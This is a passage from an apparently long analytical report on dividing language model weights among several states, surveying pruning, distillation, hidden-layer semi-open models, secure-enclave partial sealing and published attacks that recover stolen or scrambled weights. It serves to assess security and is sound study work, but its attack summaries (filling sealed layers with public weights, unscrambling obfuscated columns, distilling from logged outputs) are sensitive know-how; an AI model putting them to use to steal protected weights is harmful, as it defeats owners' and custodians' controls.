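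REAP's success was also uneven. Kimi K2, which has about a trillion weights, did no worse at fixing software after losing half its experts (57.6%, against 55.4% before). But its score for using tools over several turns fell from 35.5% to 16.4%, and its multiple-choice score fell from 78.0% to 64.3%. Scoring experts on general web pages instead of programming examples also made accuracy at writing code collapse, in some models to zero.

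*English Calibration Erodes Lithuanian in Expert-Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) later found a similar limit in four newer open models. It used English text to choose which experts REAP would remove, and the models lost some of their ability in Lithuanian. An expert that no sample token reaches scores zero, so REAP deletes it first, even if it is essential for something missing from the sample.

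REAM merges low-scoring experts into similar high-scoring ones instead of deleting them. *Prune, Don't Merge* (2026) compared it with REAP on multilingual commercial tasks and favours deletion. *Router Sensitivity Under Lightweight Fine-Tuning Identifies Prunable Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) lightly fine-tunes a model to rank its experts, then deletes the lowest-ranked ones from the original model. *Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier method that tries every subset of a layer's experts and keeps the subset that best reproduces the layer's output. All of these methods require the full set of experts at the start.

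If three states each held a third of the experts, any two of them would be missing 33%, which is between the two levels that Lasby and colleagues tested. They could not choose which third was missing, so their result might be close to REAP's or to the one in the last column of the table. A project that gave out experts at random would not know which until it tested the model.

### Repair with the original model as a teacher

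Companies also prune models on purpose and then retrain them at length. NVIDIA's Minitron project trains only the largest model of a family from scratch and makes the smaller ones by cutting it down. It repairs the damage with distillation, in which a smaller model, the student, learns to imitate a larger one, the teacher. In ordinary training, each piece of text tells a model only which token came next. In distillation, the student also learns what probability the teacher gave to every other token. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026), which used the same approach for a Polish model, gives the quantity to minimise:

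L = KL(σ(z_t / T) ‖ σ(z_s / T))

Here z_t and z_s are the teacher's and the student's raw scores for each possible next token. The function σ turns scores into probabilities, and T is a setting that evens out those probabilities. KL measures how far the second set of probabilities is from the first, and is zero when the two are identical.

*Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024) reports that NVIDIA made Minitron 8B from a model with 15 billion weights, using a fortieth of the tokens used to train Nemotron-3 8B, an earlier model of the same size. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* reports that Minitron needed less than 3% of the original training data and beat models of equal size trained from scratch by up to 16% on MMLU. Counted in tokens, Minitron 8B's completion cost is about 0.025, far below the 0.3 estimated earlier from the experiment by Xu and colleagues, who also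 cut a model to about half its size.

But the two figures measure different things. NVIDIA still had the teacher, and counting the student's tokens leaves out the computation used to run it. NVIDIA also started from a model that had been trained far more than Xu's. Both ended up with a model smaller than the original, so a coalition that wanted the original back would have to compare its result with the 15-billion-weight teacher.

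A coalition would mainly lack the teacher, because nobody can run the whole model once one state withdraws. But the state that computed the final step could have saved the probabilities from earlier joint use. If a million people had each received a thousand tokens a day, the record would pass 94 billion tokens in about three months. Minitron used roughly that many for one repair.

Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth remained poor at arithmetic even after long retraining. NVIDIA made it by deleting half the layers of Llama-3.1-8B and training the remainder by distillation on about 94 billion tokens. When Shrestha and colleagues tested it, after some fine-tuning of their own, it solved 23.9% of the GSM8K problems, about half the original's score. On the single-digit sums, the original scored 58%. With half its layers deleted it scored 13%, little better than the 10% expected from guessing among ten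 digits, and the distillation did not restore the skill. The researchers treat this as only suggestive, because the Minitron model differed from their own in the number of layers deleted, the way they were chosen, and the training that followed. They also note that NVIDIA reported stronger results after further training on mathematics and code, which the released version had not received. Still, 94 billion tokens may not be enough for a coalition that wants a model for technical work.

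*LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024) reports that NVIDIA made a second version by thinning every layer instead, and that it did better than the version with fewer layers. The first Minitron paper also recommends thinning layers rather than removing them for models of up to 15 billion weights. The FLAP results in *Small LLMs* favoured thinned layers too, which together with NVIDIA's results suggests that a state holding a slice of every layer would be easier to do without than one holding complete layers. The evidence is not conclusive, because NVIDIA chose which slices to discard.

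### The Miqu leak and splitting weights by their digits

States could divide each weight instead of dividing the list of weights. A weight is usually 16 binary digits, or bits, so one state could hold the first few bits of every weight and others the rest. An accident in January 2024 showed that such a division might protect little.

An unknown user posted Miqu-1-70B, a model with about 70 billion weights, on the forum 4chan. The model was quantised, meaning that each weight had been rounded to one of a small number of values to save memory. Users suspected that it came from the French AI company Mistral, and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed this on 31 January, according to TechBriefly (2024). VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model nearing GPT-4 performance* quotes his explanation that an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access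 customers" had leaked a quantised and watermarked version of an old model. Mistral had retrained that model from Meta's Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few selected customers.

The leaked low-precision copy was good enough to use. In most early tests by hobbyists, it matched or beat Mixtral, then Mistral's strongest open model, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. On one benchmark, only GPT-4 did better. These informal tests did not compare the copy with Mistral's full-precision original. In *Might consider attribution*, a discussion on the leaked model's page, several users still asked for the original 16-bit version, and one guessed that whoever posted the model had only the low-precision files.

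People trained the model further despite the missing digits. Someone converted the leaked weights to a higher-precision format, and the developer of *Senku 70B Full GGUF* fine-tuned that copy. Conversion cannot restore the digits lost to rounding, but it puts the weights in a form that training software can adjust. On the model's page, the developer reports measuring a score of 84.89 on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding.

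Controlled measurements also show that the later digits of the weights add little. Men and colleagues rounded the weights of Llama-2-7B to 4 bits, which allows sixteen values, and its MMLU score fell from 45.4 to 44.9. Deleting 27% of its layers lowered the score more, to 44.0. Lasby and colleagues deleted experts from a copy of Kimi K2 that was already at 4 bits.

Suppose three states split a weight of 0.2731, with A holding the 2, B the 7 and C the 31. A alone knows that the weight is between 0.2 and 0.3, and A and B together know it almost exactly. B and C together cannot tell 0.2731 from 0.9731. A therefore has most of a working model, and B and C cannot really stop A from using it. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Whoever holds the last 12 bits of every weight has 105 gigabytes but almost no power to stop the holder of the other 35 from using the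 model.

Good quantisation software needs the complete weights, because it uses a separate scale for each group of weights and corrects for its own rounding errors. A state with only the raw leading digits of each weight would have a rougher model than a quantised copy, though it could fine-tune that model.

Secret sharing avoids the imbalance by giving out random numbers in place of digits. For a weight w, stored as a whole number, the project picks two random numbers r and s. It gives r to A, s to B and w − r − s to C, with all arithmetic done modulo 2^16. Any two states together then learn nothing about w. But nobody can run the model on these shares in the ordinary way. Either someone adds them up and then has the whole model, or the states compute on them jointly, which brings back the overhead of multiparty computation that layer splitting was meant to avoid.

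### Who chooses what is missing

Engineers who prune a model try to remove the parts that matter least. Gromov and colleagues looked for the block that changed the activations least, Men and colleagues removed the layers with the lowest influence, and REAP removed the experts that contributed least. They chose these parts by running the intact model on sample text, which a coalition cannot do once a state has left. A custody scheme can instead give each state parts that the model depends on heavily. Pruning results therefore tend to be better than what a coalition could achieve without a shard.

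Gromov and colleagues also tried deleting the layers just before the last one, a rule that does not require running the intact model. Before healing, this did much worse than choosing the block by angle, but after healing the two gave similar results. A coalition missing a block near the end of the network might therefore do about as well as the researchers, provided it had the final layer. Men and colleagues found that removing only the final layer from Llama-2-7B raised its perplexity from 7.6 to 13.4. Nearly all of the harm came from losing that layer's feed-forward step, which seems to work as part of the output step.

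Nepal's results show that the same division can protect one model well and another badly. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and both of its critical layers for mathematics are in the middle third. Qwen-2.5-7B has 28, and its critical layer is in the last third. Neither model could write coherent text without its first layers. If three states each held a third of Llama, the first two would each hold something that the others need, and the third would hold the final layers. With Qwen, the middle state would hold no layer that was critical on its own in these tests. Losing that state's nine or ten layers together could still harm the model, because Shrestha and colleagues warn that the harm from losing several layers cannot be worked out from the harm of losing each one.

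*Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (2026) argues that which layers a model can spare depends on the model, the sample text and the measure of performance. A shard that hardly matters for conversation might be vital for writing code, so the states would need to test how much each shard matters for the uses they most want to prevent.

The states could test this without assembling the model. During a joint run, one state would skip its layers by passing its incoming activations on unchanged, and its partners would measure how much worse the answers became. Repeating the test with different boundaries between shards would show which division leaves every coalition worst off, but not how much of the lost performance a coalition could recover.

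A network's design also affects how much each layer matters. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) trained a standard transformer and a variant called Keel on the same 250 billion tokens, then removed layers one at a time. Removing an early layer did more damage in Keel than in the standard model. Keel's designers wanted to waste fewer layers, but states planning a joint model might want the same thing because withholding a layer would then be a stronger veto.

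Mixture-of-experts models can concentrate critical weights even further. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) traced the extreme activations in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which can be up to 100,000 times larger than other activations, to a single expert in each of three early layers. If the model depends on these experts, three states could hold one each. But a coalition with the rest of the model may be able to retrain such small parts quickly. Pruning studies measure how much performance drops when a part is removed, and the drop can be severe even when the part takes little compute to replace.

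## Hiding the first layers compared with hiding the last layers

Some companies want customers to be able to adapt a language model but not copy it. They can publish most of its layers and keep the rest on their own servers, which makes the model semi-open. This is a form of split custody in which customers hold nearly all the layers. The company's protection depends on how well someone can replace the hidden ones.

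Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Archilles' Heel in Semi-open LLMs*, tested which layers a company should hide. When they hid the first two of Llama2-70B's 80 layers, an attacker who retrained the model recovered nothing useful, but when they hid the last two, the attacker recovered about three quarters of the model's performance. If this applies to custody, a state holding the first layers has a much stronger veto than one holding the last. But the attacker used less than a ten-thousandth of the original training, so its failures are weak evidence about what a state could do.

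### The recovery test

The attacker has the open layers, knows the architecture of the hidden ones, and can query the complete model. It collects the model's answers, adds randomly initialized substitutes for the hidden layers to the open ones, and fine-tunes the resulting model on the questions and answers.

Huang and colleagues tried three versions of this attack. One changes every weight, like the joint retraining in DeepMind's 2018 test, and another changes only the hidden layers. The third, which they call SEM, trains a substitute for the hidden layers to reproduce the real layers' output activations. A coalition that had kept records of a joint run could do the same.

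They measured success with the recovery ratio. For a set I of hidden layers, it is

R(I) = S(I) / S₀

where S₀ is the original model's score on a test and S(I) is the score of the retrained model. They averaged this ratio over sixteen tests of common sense, reading, factual knowledge, programming, mathematics and general ability. Unlike completion cost, the recovery ratio fixes the amount of training and measures the performance.

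A recovery ratio of 22% can mean that the attacker recovered nothing, because a model can earn points on some tests by guessing. PIQA, a test of physical common sense, offers two answers to each question, so guessing scores 50%. The intact Llama2-70B scored 80.7%, and a model that only guesses therefore has a recovery ratio of 62% on this test. Averaged over all sixteen tests, a useless model has a ratio of roughly 22% to 26%.

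### Results for Llama2-70B

The table shows some of Llama2-70B's scores after the attacker retrained every weight. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most plausible ending to a short passage, and HumanEval tests whether it can write short programs.

| Test | Guessing | Intact model | First two layers hidden | Last two layers hidden | All layers hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 50% | 80.7% | 50.5% | 79.1% | 50.8% |
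| HellaSwag | 25% | 82.2% | 25.8% | 79.5% | 26.7% |
| MMLU | 25% | 63.1% | 23.2% | 63.6% | 23.0% |
| TriviaQA | about 0% | 73.5% | 0.0% | 52.7% | 0.0% |
| GSM8K | about 0% | 53.2% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 0.0% |
| HumanEval | about 0% | 25.0% | 0.0% | 13.4% | 0.0% |
| Average recovery ratio | | | 22% | 75% | 23% |

With the first two layers hidden, the retrained model scored at guessing level on every test in the table. With the last two hidden, it answered multiple-choice questions about as well as the original, but solved only about half as many mathematics and programming problems. Part of this gap may come from the training examples. Half were practice questions for MMLU and half were general instructions, so few concerned mathematics or programming.

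Hiding the last two layers therefore gives little protection, even against an attacker with a small budget. The study's later version, the 2025 workshop paper *On-Premises LLM Deployment Demands a Middle Path*, similarly finds that keeping only the output layer in secure hardware is insufficient for large models. Other researchers have computed a model's final layer almost exactly from its answers. DeepMind's game-playing agent A3C was also easiest to repair in its upper layers.

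### Results for five models

Huang and colleagues then looked for the fewest layers a company needs to hide, always starting from the first. Their method, SCARA, replaces the first layer with random numbers and measures the model's prediction error before any retraining. It then does the same with the first two layers, the first three, and so on. It stops when the error is within 5% of the error of a model made entirely of random numbers.

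In Llama2-7B, randomising the first layer alone raised the error to about 11.1, compared with 11.2 when every layer was random. Both errors are worse than the 10.4 (the natural logarithm of 32,000) that would result from giving equal probability to each of the model's 32,000 tokens.

The next table shows the average recovery ratios when the attacker retrained all the weights. The comparison scheme in the fourth column leaves only the first six layers open and adds noise to the model's output.

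| Model | Layers SCARA hid | Ratio with those layers hidden | Ratio with all but six hidden | Ratio with all hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-70B | 2 of 80 (2.5% of weights) | 21.9% | 21.8% | 22.8% |
| Llama2-7B | 1 of 32 (3.2%) | 25.3% | 24.4% | 25.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 of 32 (3.2%) | 22.5% | 22.4% | 22.8% |
| Phi-2 (2.7 billion weights) | 2 of 32 (6.3%) | 23.9% | 22.3% | 22.4% |
| Phi-1.5 (1.3 billion weights) | 2 of 24 (8.3%) | 26.2% | 25.3% | 25.4% |

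The other two attacks did no better. On Llama2-70B, retraining only the hidden layers gave a ratio of 22.6%, and SEM gave 22.4%.

These figures are the basis for the claim that hiding 2.5% of Llama2-70B protects about as well as hiding 92.5% or 100% of it. They are close because nearly every attack in the table failed completely. When all the layers are hidden, the attacker has to train a 70-billion-weight model from scratch on 51,000 examples, which cannot work. The attack also fails completely with only two layers hidden, but that does not mean the two tasks are equally hard. One might need a thousand times more training than the other, and both would still score at guessing level with so few examples.

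### Which single layers were hardest to restore

The team also hid one layer at a time at different depths of Llama2-7B, which has 32 layers, and retrained all the weights each time. In the table, layer 0 is the first layer. The ratios are averaged in a slightly different way, under which a model with every layer hidden scores 31%.

| Hidden layer | Error before retraining | Recovery ratio | MMLU (intact 45.8%) | GSM8K (intact 20.2%) |
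|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.1 | 31% | 24.3% | 0.0% |
| 16 | 10.4 | 37% | 43.2% | 0.0% |
| 20 | 8.9 | 51% | 49.4% | 0.0% |
| 24 | 6.1 | 69% | 49.7% | 0.8% |
| 28 | 3.4 | 80% | 50.8% | 6.9% |
| 30 | 3.1 | 86% | 50.6% | 15.8% |

Hiding any of the layers tested before layer 16 gave a ratio close to the 31% of a useless model. From layer 16 on, the later the hidden layer, the more the attacker recovered. Multiple-choice ability returned at earlier hidden layers than arithmetic, which barely returned unless the hidden layer was near the end.

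The change came at different depths in other models. Mistral-7B also has 32 layers, but its recovery ratio stayed near guessing level until the hidden layer was about three quarters of the way through. In Phi-2, which has 32 layers too, the ratio was 29% when the first two layers were hidden and 56% when the next two were. OPT-350M, a much smaller model, showed no clear change. The attacker recovered between 81% and 91% wherever the hidden layers were, and the middle layers were slightly harder to restore than the first. Huang and colleagues suggest that the change comes later in larger models, although Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B are about the same size.

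Hiding a layer after the first few probably protects a model less than these results suggest. The attacker always replaced the missing layer with random numbers, but it could have skipped the layer instead, which Nepal and colleagues found did little harm for most layers. A random layer does more harm because it adds noise to the activations that every later layer receives. A coalition that lacked only the tenth layer of such a model could probably do without it, even though the model was useless when random numbers replaced that layer.

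The first layers of a language model are an exception, since neither skipping them nor replacing them with an average of their neighbours works. The evidence that they are hard to replace therefore comes from more than one method.

Hiding even part of the first layer can hinder recovery. With only one of the four weight matrices in the attention step of Llama2-7B's first layer hidden, about 0.25% of the model, the attacker recovered 85%. Hiding the whole attention step, about 1% of the model, reduced this to 56%, and hiding the complete layer reduced it to guessing level.

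In a custody scheme with three states, these results would give state A, which holds the first third, the strongest veto. State B's position is less clear, since the middle third of Llama2-7B includes layers on both sides of the change. State C would have the weakest veto, but nobody tested removing the whole last third, and restoring ten final layers would presumably be harder than restoring one.

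### The transition layer

Huang and colleagues explain the pattern with a theorem that a deep network has a transition layer. Even a small error in restoring a layer before the transition layer makes the model useless, while an error in a later layer does not necessarily do so.

The theorem concerns a simplified transformer. If X is a table with one row of activations for each token, every layer computes

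X_new = (I + A) X

Here A contains the attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on every other, and the identity matrix I represents the residual connection. Each layer therefore adds a weighted average of all the tokens' lists to each token's list.

The activations have a part that all the tokens share and a part that differs between tokens. In the proof, each layer exactly doubles the shared part, because the residual connection carries it forward and the averaging adds an equal copy. The differences grow more slowly, by a factor of at most 1 + β per layer, where β is a number between 0 and 1 that bounds how much of the differences the averaging preserves.

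Suppose that a badly restored layer adds something to the shared part. If the layer is a fraction p of the way through a network of L layers, about (1 − p)L layers remain, and they multiply the addition by about 2^((1−p)L). Over the whole network, the differences grow by at most (1 + β)^L. As L increases, the shared part overwhelms the differences whenever 2^(1−p) is greater than 1 + β, which is the same as

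p < p* = log₂(2 / (1 + β))

Every token then ends up with the same activations, so the model can no longer distinguish the words in its input. With β = 0.5, p* is about 0.41, so in an 80-layer model roughly the first 33 layers would come before the transition. With β = 0.9, only the first five would.

The theorem holds in the limit of infinitely many layers, and real networks are too shallow for its full effect. With β = 0.5 and a restored layer three tenths of the way through the network, the depth-dependent part of the bound falls by a factor of about 600 over 80 layers, but only 13 over 32. Llama2-7B has 32 layers, so the theorem would not guarantee that the differences between its tokens disappear.

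The simplified layers are a more serious problem. They have no feed-forward step, which can keep tokens distinct in a real transformer. They also add the averaged activations unchanged, whereas real attention first transforms them with learned weights. The exact doubling requires the attention weights each token receives, including from itself, to sum to 1. This is impossible in a language model unless every token attends only to itself, because tokens can't attend to later ones.

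The equations also suggest that the theorem hardly distinguishes a damaged model from an intact one, although Huang and colleagues do not discuss this. In the equations, every layer doubles the shared part whatever its weights are, so an intact network would also end up with identical lists for almost any input. A badly restored layer of this form also could not add anything to the shared part that an intact layer would not.

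Rounding the weights introduces small errors in every layer, yet the rounded copies of Llama2-7B and Miqu still worked well. This contradicts the strongest reading of the theorem, that any small error in an early layer ruins the model.

Huang and colleagues have some direct evidence that errors grow. When they added a little random noise to the weights of Llama2-7B's first layer, the activations drifted further from the originals at each later layer. But they measured the absolute difference, and activations usually grow as they pass through a transformer, so the relative error may have grown much less.

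The formula is also hard to check because β would have to be obtained from a real model. A transition halfway through Llama2-7B would imply a β of about 0.41, and one three quarters of the way through Mistral-7B about 0.19. The team found both transitions by experiment rather than predicting them from β, so the theorem is better understood as a possible explanation than as a tool for deciding where to divide a model.

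### The attacker's budget

The standard training set contained 51,000 examples of at most 512 tokens each. The attack on Llama2-70B used it for three epochs, and the attacks on the smaller models used it for five. The table compares these budgets with the 2 trillion tokens used to pretrain Llama 2, and with the 1% of that amount that a coalition might use secretly.

| Training run | Tokens processed | Share of original training |
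|---|---|---|
| Llama2-70B, 51,000 examples | at most 78 million | 0.004% |
| Llama2-7B, 51,000 examples | at most 131 million | 0.007% |
| Llama2-7B, 500,000 examples | at most 1.3 billion | 0.06% |
| Coalition using 1% | 20 billion | 1% |

The result for Llama2-70B therefore shows only that this method needs more than 0.004% of the original training to restore the first two layers. The actual amount could be 0.01% or 50%. DeepMind's 2018 test, by contrast, gave only upper bounds.

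Some evidence suggests that a moderately larger budget would not help. When the team increased the training set for Llama2-7B from 51,000 to 500,000 examples, the average recovery ratio rose only from 25.3% to 25.8%. The model's MMLU score rose from 24.3% to 26.4%, still close to guessing. But these results don't show how much more training recovery would take. A model of this size trained from scratch would also be guessing on most of the tests after 1.3 billion tokens, though it would eventually learn to pass them. The repairs by Xu and colleagues and by NVIDIA used 50 billion tokens or more.

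The training settings may also have limited the attacks. Both attacks that fine-tuned the assembled model used a learning rate of 0.00002, which suits small adjustments to weights that are already good. With the optimiser used, each weight moves by roughly the learning rate at every step. The attack on Llama2-70B ran for about 1,200 steps with a gradually falling rate, so a weight in the new layer could move by only about 0.01 in total, which is no more than the typical size of its random starting value. The layer could hardly have changed much. The run with 500,000 examples had enough steps for larger changes and still failed, so the learning rate cannot be the whole explanation.

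SEM used a higher learning rate and went through its examples thirty times, yet it also failed. This is the result most favourable to split custody, because former partners would probably try to imitate the missing layers in the same way. Huang and colleagues attribute the failure to the later layers, which amplify the substitute's small errors. But a coalition could train the substitute on records of billions of tokens, then fine-tune it together with the layers it already held, so that the later layers adapted to the remaining errors.

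To be useful to states, an experiment would give the attacker increasing amounts of training, perhaps from 0.01% to 10% of the original amount, and record when each ability returned. It would also start from the best available substitute for the missing weights instead of random numbers. States could then estimate how much training recovery takes, instead of relying on one failed attempt with very little training.

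### Later attacks on protected weights

Huang and colleagues revised their paper in January and October 2025. No one appears to have published an attack on their scheme that uses a much larger budget. Researchers have instead concentrated on a related protection in which the user receives all the weights, but some are scrambled and only a secure chip can unscramble them.

Those schemes have fared badly. In 2025 *Game of Arrows* described an attack that recovered the private weights with over 98% accuracy from every lightweight scrambling scheme it tested. It also proposed a stronger defence, ArrowCloak. In August 2026 *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* described an attack on ArrowCloak, which reused the same secret mask and so left a pattern that the attacker could find and remove. A month later *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* reported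 an attack on scrambled weights that succeeded almost perfectly at every stage on BERT-Base, a small language model. The attack recovered the weights themselves instead of using fine-tuning to compensate for missing ones.

None of these attacks would work on a shard that a state had kept to itself, because they recover information that scrambled weights still contain. But the history of ArrowCloak shows the risk of relying on a defence because the first attacks on it failed. *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (2025) objects that the security of one scheme for releasing protected weights rests on the presumed difficulty of reversing a transformation, with no proof linking it to an established cryptographic problem. The same objection applies to withholding the first layers of a language model, because the transition-layer theorem describes how errors spread through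 a network but puts no lower limit on the computation needed to correct them.

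## Models partly sealed in secure hardware

When a company installs a model on a customer's phone or laptop, the customer can usually copy the weights out of the device's memory. To prevent this, engineers have put a few of the model's layers in an enclave (technically, a trusted execution environment), a protected part of the processor whose contents even the device's owner cannot read, and left the other layers exposed. A customer who wants to steal the model then faces much the same problem as a coalition that lacks one shard.

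Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *No Privacy Left Outside*, tested five of these schemes and found that none gave much protection. Companies often make such models by fine-tuning a public one, so the team's attacker used the public model's layers in place of the sealed ones. A coalition could do the same only if the jointly owned model was closely related to a public one.

### Why engineers sealed only some layers

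Enclaves are slow. On a desktop computer, three image classifiers processed 1.6 to 7.7 images a second inside the enclave and 103 to 495 on the graphics processor. Real-time use needs about 30 images a second. The smallest devices cannot fit a complete model in secure memory, since low-end chips have only tens of kilobytes of it, according to *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026).

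Engineers therefore looked for a small part of the model that contained what made it valuable. If they had found one, a thief with the exposed layers would do no better than a thief who could only query the model, which is all a thief can do when the enclave holds everything.

Speed is now less of a reason to seal only part of a model. NVIDIA's newer data-centre chips have a protected mode that can run entire large models, as *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) points out. These chips are expensive for ordinary users. *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) puts the price of one, the H100, at about $30,000, while a consumer chip without the feature costs less than $2,000. States that share a data centre could afford the protected chips, so partial sealing matters to them mainly as a source of experiments on missing layers.

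### Five schemes and one attack

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned public versions of three image classifiers, AlexNet, ResNet18 and VGG16, on each of four image datasets, which gave them twelve private models to steal.

The attacker first works out the victim model's design and downloads a public model with the same design. It copies the victim's exposed layers into the public model and keeps the public weights where the victim's are sealed. It then uses the victim to label some pictures, fewer than 1% as many as the victim was trained on, and fine-tunes the combined model on those labels. For CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training pictures in 100 categories, that means fewer than five labels per category on average. The victim returns only a label for each picture, without probabilities, so former partners in a joint project would have much richer records.

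In the table, the accuracy is the average over the twelve stolen models, and the last column gives the ratio that the study reports.

| Scheme | What the enclave held | Accuracy of stolen model | Ratio to full sealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 84% | 4.28 |
| DarkneTZ | The last layer | 78% | 3.92 |
| Serdab | The first four layers | 79% | 4.03 |
| Magnitude | The largest 1% of weights | 76% | 3.91 |
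| SOTER | A random 20% of layers | 73% | 3.76 |
| ShadowNet | Non-linear steps, with the other layers scrambled | 78% | 4.28 |
| Full sealing | Everything | 24% | 1.00 |

Full sealing cut the attacker's accuracy by 60 percentage points, while the five schemes cut it by 5 to 11. ShadowNet's enclave held only steps that have no weights, such as setting negative numbers to zero. ShadowNet scrambled the weights to protect them, but the attacker recovered 95% of them by comparing the scrambled weights with the public model's.

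The ratios in the study's introduction, 3.76 to 3.92 against 4.24 with nothing sealed, do not match its results table. ShadowNet's 4.28 also looks wrong, because the twelve accuracies in the same table give about 3.98. Neither discrepancy changes the conclusion.

The ratios depend heavily on how well a thief does against a fully sealed model, though. Such a thief scored only 15% for ResNet18 on CIFAR-100. In *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, a thief with a more modern public model and 1% of the training data scored 68% on the same dataset without seeing any private weights. Better public models therefore make even a fully sealed model easier to imitate, which shrinks the ratio even if partial sealing hasn't improved.

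Zhang and colleagues then raised the share of the computation inside the enclave until the thief did no better than under full sealing. On average, this took 82% of the computation when they sealed layers from the last backwards, 91% when they sealed the largest weights, and 95% when they sealed layers from the first onwards or at random. The amount also varied unpredictably. For AlexNet, sealing the last 39% was enough for two image datasets, but the other two required 100%. A state holding a third of a model's layers would be well below most of these figures.

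Keeping the training data secret was easier. Once the enclave held the last layers, which accounted for about 17% of the computation on average, an attacker could do no better than guess whether a particular picture was in the private training set. This might matter to states that contribute confidential data to a joint model.

### Why the exposed layers gave so much away

Zhang and colleagues blame the order of work, in which a company fine-tunes a public model on its private data before deciding which part to seal. Fine-tuning adjusts weights throughout the network, so the exposed layers contain private knowledge too. *Amulet* (2025) makes the same point about schemes that seal only a small component.

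The public model also helps the thief because it resembles the sealed part. For each weight,

w_private = w_public + Δ

where Δ is the change that fine-tuning made. An attacker who fills the gap with random numbers lacks all of w_private in the sealed layers, but one who fills it with public weights lacks only Δ. If the change is small, the stitched model works fairly well from the start, and a few hundred answers may be enough to repair it.

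This probably explains most of the contrast with Huang and colleagues' results on language models, where hiding the first two layers defeated an attacker who filled them with random numbers. The networks and tasks differed, so the comparison is not controlled.

Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *TensorShield*, use the resemblance to decide what to seal. They score each tensor, or block of weights, by multiplying two quantities:

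criticality = importance in training × (1 − similarity to the public model)

The similarity compares which parts of a picture the two models rely on. A tensor that behaves exactly like its public counterpart scores zero, because a thief can download the counterpart. Sealing the highest-scoring tensors gave almost the same protection as sealing everything and ran 5.85 times as fast on average. But the team decided how many tensors to seal by simulating an attack and stopping when the thief's accuracy was close to what it would be under full sealing, so a thief who trains better than the simulated one might still succeed.

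The value of a custodian's shard therefore depends on how much it differs from the best substitute available to the others. A state could hold thirty layers and still have little power if the others can download thirty similar ones.

### Dividing a model before private training

Zhang and colleagues propose separating the private part of a model before training instead of after. Their method, TEESlice, starts with a public model, the backbone, and never changes its weights. The company adds small new pieces called slices, which run alongside the backbone's layers, and trains only the slices on its private data. The slices then contain everything private, so the company can expose the backbone without revealing anything private.

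The slices must be small enough for the enclave. TEESlice first adds many of them, each about an eighteenth the size of the backbone layer it accompanies, and learns a score for how much each contributes. It then repeatedly deletes the lowest-scoring slices and retrains the rest, as long as accuracy stays within 1% of the original model's.

The enclave also has to hide the activations that it sends to the graphics processor, because a thief could use a slice's inputs and outputs to train a replacement. It adds a random mask r to the activations h and subtracts the mask's effect afterwards:

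g(h) = g(h + r) − g(r)

Here g is a backbone layer's multiplication by its weights. If g multiplies by 3, h is 5 and the mask r is 8, the processor receives h + r = 13 and returns 39, and the enclave subtracts g(r) = 24 to get 15. The enclave needs a new mask each time and has to know g(r) in advance. Preparing the masks, or noise, beforehand is risky if done carelessly. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* describes an algebraic attack that uses many queries against schemes that prepare their noise this way.

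In the same twelve tests, models stolen from TEESlice averaged 29% accuracy, compared with 24% under full sealing. The enclave did 4.95% of the computation on average. TEESlice handled 41 to 86 images a second, about 18 times as many as with full sealing but fewer than with nothing sealed. Accuracy was nearly unchanged on average for ResNet18 and VGG16, although ResNet18's score on CIFAR-100 fell from 79.9% to 76.8%.

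Zhang and colleagues also gave the thief up to 30,000 answers from the victim and found no significant difference between TEESlice and full sealing. This shows that the exposed backbone does not help the thief, but both kinds of model may still be easy to imitate for someone with a lot of data.

States could adapt this design by giving every member a copy of a general model and dividing among themselves only the slices that provide its most sensitive skills. A member that withdrew its slices would take those skills away from the others but leave them with the general model. Nobody appears to have tested whether skills such as advanced hacking can be confined to slices. A coalition that had the training data could train new slices, which might take little computing power because slices are small. The thieves in TEESlice's tests had little of the private data, so the method protects a model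 only as long as the data stays secret.

Distance is another problem. Even inside one computer, moving data between the enclave and the graphics processor took 36% of TEESlice's running time, while computation on the graphics processor took 3%. If the slices were in different countries, each use of a slice by the backbone would require a round trip between them, which could bring back much of the delay that makes it impractical to divide every layer among states.

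### Tests on language models

Zhang and colleagues also tested TEESlice on BART, an early language model, using three text-classification tasks. Stolen copies averaged 55.5% accuracy, compared with 56.1% under full sealing and 81.5% with nothing sealed. Li and colleagues extended the method to large language models using LoRA, which keeps a model's weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. They report the same level of protection as full sealing.

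Schemes that scramble the weights, such as ArrowCloak, share a weakness. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* finds that seven published methods are all special cases of one formula:

W_exposed = (W + S + L) D Π

S changes a few of the weights, L adds a mask with a simple structure, D rescales the columns of the table of weights, and Π shuffles the columns. None of these steps mixes the columns together, and S and L hide only part of each column. An attacker can therefore remove most of the scrambling and recover the original order by matching each column to the most similar one in the public model. The attacker uses the public model here for comparison, not to replace missing layers.

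The study attacked BERT, an image model, and two Qwen2.5 language models with about 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights. Against six protections, the stolen models averaged between 90.0% and 90.6% accuracy, compared with 91.1% when nothing was sealed and 62.5% when everything was. A new defence that does mix columns and rows reduced the stolen models' accuracy to 62.2%. But the study tested this defence only against the existing attack, without adapting the attack to it, and does not claim that the defence is secure in general.

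All these victim models were fine-tuned from public ones, and most of the tasks involved choosing one of a few labels, such as whether a review is positive. These results give little evidence of how well a stolen model would write software or reason at length, the abilities that declined most when engineers deleted layers.

### What counts as recovering a model

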